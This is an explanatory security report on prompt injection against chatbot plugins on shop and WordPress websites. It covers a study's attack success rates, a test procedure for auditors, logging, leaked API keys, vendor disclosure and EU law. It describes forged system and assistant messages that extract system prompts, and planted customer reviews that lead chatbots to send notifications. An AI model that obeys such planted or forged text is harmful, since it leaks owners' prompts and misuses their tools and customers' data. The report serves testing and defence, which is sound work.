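The measured attack success rates may be too high. Kaya and colleagues kept the best of five versions of each attack, based on trials with some of the models. The rates are therefore fair for a determined attacker, who could make the same selection, but too high for a casual attacker who tries only one idea. The chatbots may also have made up some of the apparent leaks in the live test.

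Other choices probably made the rates too low. The researchers tried no advanced attacks, avoided special characters that some plugins remove, and didn't change their wording after a refusal, though contestants would have.

The live results are a rough check on the laboratory tests, and they give no sign that those tests greatly exaggerated the danger. Forged system messages extracted the prompt from 56% of live chatbots and in 58% of laboratory runs on OpenAI's models. Forged assistant messages worked on 55% of live chatbots but in only about 40% of laboratory runs across all 11 models. The researchers counted paraphrased prompts as leaks in the live test, which may explain some of the difference.

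The simulation was also simple, with one shop, two ready-made tools and short conversations, and it isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the success rates. The averages give each of the 11 models equal weight, although success rates for a single attack often ran from 0 to 100% depending on the model. Nobody can convert these averages into a rate for real websites without knowing which models those websites use. Kaya and colleagues tried to find out by asking live chatbots for their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends, but the answers were unreliable because many chatbots repeated dates from the owner's documents.

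Models and their interfaces have changed since then. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI flags an API change for edited history in its guide to the model. A plugin that moves to GPT-6.2 could behave differently when a visitor forges a message, so the old result needs retesting.

The study's most reliable findings are the large differences between designs, because the researchers tested each design with the same attacks and models. Its results for new defences are less reliable because, as the conference's reviewers pointed out, nobody had tested these defences against strong adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues' results show how badly defences can do against such attackers. The 40 to 75% reduction from hardened tool instructions is best read as a result against attackers who don't adapt.

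### A test procedure for one chatbot

The website owner's permission may not be enough for a test, because the attacks also pass through the plugin company's server and the model provider. The auditor should check both companies' terms first. Some plugin companies welcome such tests, and the company behind P1 runs a bug bounty programme. When Kaya and colleagues tested live chatbots, they put their contact details in every request and used only temporary sessions.

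Most testing should take place on a private copy of the site, because hundreds of runs on the live site could fill the owner's dashboard with fake conversations or use up the quota. The copy needs the same plugin version, model, system prompt and tool instructions as the live site, but with the tools connected to test accounts.

1. **Define success before starting.** Choose a harmless result that code can detect, such as a notification containing a particular made-up word. An exact match is better than asking another model to judge the reply, since that model can make mistakes or fall for the same attack.
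2. **Check the server's own rules.** Send an altered history, request another test customer's order, and try a notification to a forbidden channel. For these tests, the auditor should send the request or tool call directly, without relying on the model to make it. One success is a fault to fix, and hundreds of repeats add little because the model has no part in the decision.
3. **Measure a baseline.** Ask ordinary questions without an attack and count how often the made-up word appears anyway, and how often the chatbot refuses a legitimate request. A defence that blocks customers has a cost that the attack success rate doesn't show.
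4. **Screen the main routes.** Use at least ten wordings, three times each, for typed attacks and planted reviews. Then change one thing at a time: the model, the system prompt, the language, the tools, the placement of retrieved text, or the point in the conversation when the attack arrives. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, likewise combines adaptive attacks with isolated variables, in a method based on a study of 14 models.
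5. **Run the important cases 300 times.** These are the attacks that could do real harm and had no successes in the screening. Use as many different wordings as possible.
6. **Let someone adapt.** Ask a skilled tester who didn't build the chatbot to attack it in separate sessions of up to 20 attempts. Count sessions with a success, because the attempts within a session are not independent.

For every run, the auditor should save the date, the plugin and model versions, the temperature, the system prompt and tool instructions, the wording and language of the attack, the retrieved passages, any tool calls, and the reply. If the provider's logs are available, the auditor should also save the final message list with its roles. Errors and timeouts should be counted separately, since an attack that never reached the model isn't evidence of resistance. When anything in this list changes, the auditor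 should repeat the screening.

The results for the stove shop might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the last column gives the one-sided 95% bound.

| Test | What counts as a success | Runs | Successes | Rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered history sent to the server | The server accepts it | 10 | 0 | Pass | Not applicable |
| Another customer's order number | The server returns the order | 10 | 0 | Pass | Not applicable |
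| Typed attack, first question | Notification with the made-up word | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Planted review, first question | Notification with the made-up word | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Planted review, after ten turns | Notification with the made-up word | 60 | 3 | 5% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive sessions of up to 20 attempts | Notification with the made-up word | 10 sessions | 2 | 20% | 51% |

The bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. In this example, the chatbot appears safe against the typed attack until a skilled person gets 20 attempts. The planted review may work better in long conversations, although three successes in 60 are too few to be sure. The shop would do better to replace the free text in the notification with the two fixed messages than to spend another week refining its system prompt and measuring again. The server would then reject the made-up word every time.

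## Detecting attacks and getting plugins fixed

A test shows only how the chatbot behaved that day. Afterwards, the plugin updates, customers post new reviews and attackers try new wordings. The site's owner also needs a way to notice an attack on the live site, and a vendor who will fix the fault that allowed it.

### What the owner can see

Most dashboards in the Santa Barbara study showed neither forged messages nor the retrieved passages used for an answer. Kaya and colleagues found eight plugins that left no copy of those passages anywhere the website owner could access, even in the model provider's logs. They ran on about 11,200 of the 17,474 chatbot websites in the April 2025 count.

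The WordPress project's own AI plugin can also log the AI requests and responses that pass through WordPress's built-in functions, an optional feature introduced in *What's new in AI 1.0.0* (2026). Requests from a chatbot plugin that calls OpenAI with its own code would not appear in this log. According to WordPress, the log keeps only "short previews of prompts and responses", so it could easily leave out a planted sentence in the middle of a long passage. *What's new in AI 1.4.0* (2026) lists improvements to the log in October, but an owner should check how much text it keeps before relying on it.

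### What a useful log holds

A good log lets the owner start from one bad answer and work back to its cause.

| What to record | What it helps the owner find |
|---|---|
| The exact input sent to the model, with every role and in order | A forged message, or a review in the system role |
| The page, author and crawl date of each retrieved passage | The review to delete |
| Each tool call, its arguments and whether the server allowed it | Misuse of a tool, including attempts that the server stopped |
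| Each request that failed the history check | A visitor who is editing the conversation |
| The model, the plugin version and the version of the system prompt | An update that started the trouble |
| Each change to the API key or system prompt, and the account that made it | A stolen staff account or a missing permission check |

The plugin resends the conversation at every turn, so a simple log of the exact input would store the first question of a 20-turn chat 20 times. To avoid this repetition, the plugin can store each piece of text once and keep, for each call to the model, an ordered list of text identifiers and roles.

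Few owners will read such a log every day, so the plugin should send alerts for specific events. Failed history checks and rejected tool calls make good triggers because ordinary code can detect them. Searching for suspicious wording works much less well because it raises too many false alarms. Singh and colleagues list continuous monitoring after deployment as an unresolved problem for web applications that use language models.

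An owner who pays the model provider directly can also, without new software, compare the number of calls on the provider's usage page with the number in the plugin's log. The two should roughly match. If the usage page shows many more calls, somebody else may be using the owner's key. If it shows far fewer, somebody may have replaced the key with their own, which would send the shop's conversations to their account.

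### The privacy cost

A log this complete also contains personal data. About 5% of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted told the chatbot to ask visitors for details such as names or contact information. The answers go to the model provider and the plugin company as well as the shop, and the researchers warn that this risks violating privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR. The plugins had no built-in tools for filtering personal data. Some live chatbots revealed email addresses and past customer-service conversations.

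Attackers can also target the log itself. WPBot, a WordPress chatbot plugin, had a flaw in its transcript feature that let anyone send full conversations, along with visitors' names, email addresses and phone numbers, to an address of their choice. The security company Rapid7 (2026) published the advisory in July and recommends version 8.6.0 or later.

Reading a chat log can also be dangerous. In *Taking over AI chatbots*, Robinson describes how the security firm Prism Infosec tested SmartSearch WP, a small WordPress plugin. A visitor could get a script into the plugin's chat log by sending it in a message. When an administrator opened the log, the script ran in their browser and sent the site's ChatGPT key to the testers. In another plugin, an administrator could change the log's file type so that the web server ran text in the log as code. The developers have fixed both plugins.

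The stove shop could keep the full text for a few weeks, long enough to investigate most complaints, then delete it but keep the list of calls, roles and passage identifiers. It should limit access to those who investigate problems, and remove card numbers and passwords before logging the text. Deleting a customer's data also means deleting the copies held by the plugin company and the model provider.

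### Leaks to check for

Kaya and colleagues found several leaks that are separate from prompt injection but make it easier or more damaging. Landerer, Martinez and colleagues reported another leak in *Wild Chatbots*, an early poster from the same project, on 20 plugins and 3,094 websites. Three plugins exposed documents that site owners had uploaded, and more than 250 university websites used those plugins.

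An auditor can look for all of these leaks with an ordinary browser's developer tools, which show the page's code and every request it sends.

| Leak | Where the researchers found it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt in plain text | P7, P8, P16 and P17 | Search the page and its traffic for an unusual phrase from the prompt |
| Model provider's API key | P12 | Look for requests that go straight from the browser to the provider, and for the key itself |
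| List of active tools | P1 | Search the chat window's HTML for the tools' names |
| Tool arguments and raw results | P1 | Run a tool on a test account and compare the traffic with the chatbot's answer |
| Uploaded documents | Three plugins in the early poster | Search the traffic for a sentence from a document that the chatbot hasn't quoted |

The exposed key is the most urgent of these. Anyone who copies it can spend the owner's credit without touching the chatbot, so no setting in the plugin can limit the damage. The owner has to cancel the key with the provider and wait to put a new one into the same plugin until it sends its calls through a server. P12's developer only partly fixed the problem, even after a second notice, while the number of sites using the plugin rose from 133 to 203.

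A leaked tool list is less serious, but it tells an attacker which of thousands of chatbots are worth attacking.

### Recent flaws in WordPress AI plugins

Several advisories since 2025 describe ordinary web faults in AI plugins for WordPress rather than prompt injection. The plugins named in them are not necessarily the ones the study kept anonymous.

A small chatbot plugin from the developer AYS exposed site owners' OpenAI keys twice. In versions up to 2.0.9, outsiders could fetch the key without logging in, according to Wordfence's *AI ChatBot with ChatGPT and Content Generator by AYS*. In March 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1336* (2026) described missing permission checks that let outsiders view, change or delete the key. Version 2.7.5 fixed part of this second problem, and version 2.7.6 fixed the rest. Patchstack, which tracks WordPress flaws, lists seven patched vulnerabilities and about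 300 installations for the plugin. It lists no vulnerability disclosure programme, which would give researchers an agreed way to report faults.

Updating the plugin doesn't cancel a key that someone has already copied. SentinelOne therefore advises owners of affected sites to also replace the key and look for unusual activity in OpenAI's usage records and the website's access logs.

Other flaws let people spend the owner's money. In WPBot, anyone with the lowest level of account could make the plugin process its knowledge base again, at the owner's expense. Rapid7 published that flaw 12 days before the one in the transcript feature. In August, Rapid7 reported that AI Copilot, a plugin for generating content, returned its OpenAI key in plain text to people who had not logged in.

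A lack of advisories is weak evidence that a plugin handles roles properly. P2 and P7 each had more than ten entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so security researchers had clearly examined them. Yet for nearly two years, no one noticed that the two plugins failed to check the conversation history.

### Keys in WordPress 7.0

WordPress 7.0 moves the keys out of individual plugins. The site owner enters each provider's key once, on a screen called Connectors. Plugins then send their requests through WordPress, so their developers don't handle the keys and are less likely to expose them.

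But the keys now sit in one predictable place. The WordPress developer gziolo pointed out in *Security audit for API key storage on the Connectors screen* that the database stores them as plain text. Other developers replied that encryption needs its own secret, and that a site that changes or loses that secret, for example when it moves to another host, could no longer read its keys. They also noted that encryption wouldn't stop a malicious plugin already running on the site. The project kept plain-text storage for 7.0, although jorgefilipecosta records in *Options* a fix for a settings screen that displayed the keys in full.

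Another contributor to the same discussion tested a pre-release version and reported that any user with general permission to manage settings could replace a key. WordPress sent no notification of the change and kept no dedicated audit record. An insider could switch the site to their own account, possibly read the prompts there, and later restore the original key. Comparing the provider's count of calls with the plugin's log would reveal the switch.

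The WordPress AI plugin has offered optional key encryption since June 2026, and a developer has proposed a permanent system for storing secrets. Search Engine Journal quotes Patchstack's founder, Oliver Sild, predicting "an absolute rush by hackers to steal API keys". WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg answered that the vast majority of WordPress sites are secure. Both could be right, because there are so many WordPress sites that even a small insecure share could expose many keys. Giving the chatbot a separate key with a low spending limit would reduce the loss if the key were stolen.

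### Why the vendor's defaults matter

Most site owners use what the vendor gives them. About 5,800 of the 7,600 websites with P1 in April 2025 (76%) had a prompt written largely by the vendor, if the P1 chatbots whose prompts Kaya and colleagues extracted are typical.

The choice of template mattered as well. P1 offered a template with explicit limits on unrelated tasks, and 33% of the extracted prompts followed it. Another 36% followed the template that the researchers adapted for their "insecure" prompt, and 27% followed a template that differs from that one only in the character it gives the chatbot. So nearly two thirds had the weaker wording, although a stronger version was available. The sample includes only chatbots that revealed their prompts, so it may overstate the weak templates' share.

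Shared defaults also help attackers, who can open an account with the vendor, privately refine an attack against the standard template, and then use it on every site that kept the template.

A vendor's change may not reach every site. P1's customers had nothing to install when it moved the conversation history to its own server, but when a vendor changes a template, an existing chatbot may keep the text its owner saved earlier. Kaya and colleagues report that P1 replaced its templates, but not whether it also updated prompts already in use. An owner should compare the chatbot's prompt with the vendor's current template, and the tool instructions with the current defaults.

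### What the vendors did when told

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues sent a technical description of history forging to the vendors of all eight affected plugins. Four replied within three days.

| Plugin | Replied within three days | Forged histories | Other faults the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Fixed by December 2024 | No action on indirect injection |
| P2 | Yes | Still accepted, with a warning in the log | No action on indirect injection |
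| P7 | Yes | No fix reported | Hid the system prompt promptly |
| P12 | Yes | No fix reported | Fixed the exposed key only in part |
| P4, P11, P16, P17 | No | No fix reported | No fix reported for the visible prompts in P16 and P17 |

After disclosure, only one of the eight vendors fixed the fault, but that vendor served about 57% of the affected sites in the April 2025 count.

P1 was also well placed to act. It ran a bug bounty programme, so it had staff ready to read such reports, whereas Eurostar left its own report unanswered for weeks. It could also change its server without breaking code on customers' sites, which P2's developer had worried about. Neither explains why P1 did nothing about indirect injection, which is harder to fix because the vendor would have to separate reviews from product descriptions on thousands of differently built websites. P1 could have started more simply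 by moving retrieved text from the system role to the tool role.

The available evidence stops in November 2025, when the study appeared, and any of these plugins may have changed since. An owner can ask the vendor where the plugin stores the conversation history, which role it gives retrieved text, and when either last changed. The owner can then check the first answer by making the harmless edit to an earlier reply described in the discussion of history forging.

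### Who can fix the problem at its source

Plugin vendors can fix nearly everything, because their code controls who may write in each role. But there are many vendors, and one that never answers its email can leave a fault in place indefinitely. In May 2026, developers submitted about 700 new plugins of all kinds to WordPress each week, five times the 2024 rate.

There are only a few model providers, and a change to their interfaces would reach every plugin. But a forged message comes from the plugin's server with a valid key, in the same form as a genuine one. The provider can't refuse all assistant messages that its model didn't write, because developers use them for greetings and examples. Anthropic's limit of one system message blocked some forgeries, but the company has since relaxed it. A provider could sign its model's replies and let developers choose to reject assistant messages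 that are unsigned or altered. That would protect the assistant role in plugins whose vendors turned the setting on, but the vendors who ignored the researchers' emails probably wouldn't.

Software kits, the ready-made code that developers use to build chatbots, can help developers who never think about roles. Every plugin that copies a kit's example code has the fault if that code sends the whole conversation from the browser, but avoids it if the code sends only the new question.

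WordPress now supplies such a kit, the AI Client, introduced in version 7.0. It has separate functions for the system instruction, the prompt and the conversation history (WordPress, 2026). WordPress recommends that plugins handle prompts on the server and give the browser a narrow entry point for each feature. A separate package can send any prompt from the browser, but by default only administrators may use it, and WordPress advises against using it in distributed plugins. A plugin that follows this advice can't expose the key as P12 did.

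The AI Client doesn't check whether the history is genuine, though, and a developer can still pass the browser's copy to the history function. The announcement also lists no method specifically for retrieved text, so the developer has to choose where to put it. A plugin can state only a preference for a model, and WordPress may fall back to any compatible model that the owner has set up. This is another reason to log which model answered.

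WordPress could go further and supply a complete chatbot with safe storage. However, in its AI Client proposal, WordPress (2026) ruled out a built-in assistant and left such products to plugins.

### What WordPress's plugin review can catch

WordPress checks the plugins it distributes more closely than it did during the Santa Barbara study. It has scanned every update automatically since October 2025, according to WordPress' *A Year in the Plugins Team* (2026). In June 2026 it began holding back each release while AI models review the changes. WordPress' *Protect The Shire* (2026) announced a 24-hour delay, which the project has since cut to six hours.

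According to WordPress' *Automated security review for plugin releases*, several AI models and a malware scanner examine each release, and the system now automatically blocks any release with a high risk score. On 28 July the review caught a backdoor in an update to a plugin with about 20,000 active installations. The update was still in the waiting period, so WordPress never distributed it.

WordPress' automated review of plugin updates should help with missing permission checks and exposed keys. It is unknown whether it catches plugins that accept a forged chat history or put a customer review in the system role, because the code for both looks like normal message handling. It examines the changes in each release, so it may miss old faults in unedited code. According to WordPress' *Automated Security Review*, a site keeps the previous version when WordPress blocks an update. This keeps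 a backdoor in the new version off the site, but if the blocked update also repaired a vulnerability, the site stays vulnerable until the developer publishes another update.

The review covers only plugins that WordPress distributes. In the April 2025 count, 30% of the chatbot websites used WordPress plugins. The other 70% used general-purpose plugins, which run mostly on the vendors' own servers, where WordPress cannot inspect them.

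### Legal duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects its product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

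Whether the Act covers a plugin depends largely on where the plugin runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, explains that the Act covers software that users install or otherwise run on their own systems, but usually not software they only access remotely. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, makes the same distinction between an installed phone app and a web application.

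A paid WordPress plugin is probably covered, since the owner installs it on the website's server. If the plugin depends on a server its maker designed, that server counts as part of the product. A general-purpose plugin is harder to classify because nearly all of it runs on the vendor's server, which suggests a remote service, but the owner also adds the vendor's script to the website. The guidance isn't legally binding, and a vendor in this position needs legal advice.

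These definitions cover small plugin makers too, but may not cover those who give their software away. The Act generally doesn't treat free open-source software as placed on the market, even if it has a donation link. An individual who offers a free version has no duties for it, even if they also sell a paid one. A company that offers both has the lighter duties of an open-source "steward" for the free version. A free plugin can still count as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from another product or service. This could apply to many chatbot plugins, because a free download often leads to a paid subscription.

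Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty also applies to old products, no matter when they went on sale or whether the maker still supports them, but that makers don't have to search those products for problems. The Santa Barbara researchers' email alone would not have triggered the duty, because they reported a vulnerability and not an attack in progress. A log of forged messages from real attackers might trigger it, once the maker knew about the log.

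Many small firms may not realise that the Act concerns them. TechTarget reports that in a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 66% of respondents from small and medium-sized companies had heard of the Act, and one in five participants were unsure whether it applied to them. A shop that uses a remotely run chatbot shouldn't rely on the Act to learn of an attack. It can ask the vendor to promise in the contract to report incidents within a fixed time and to supply logs showing which conversations were affected.
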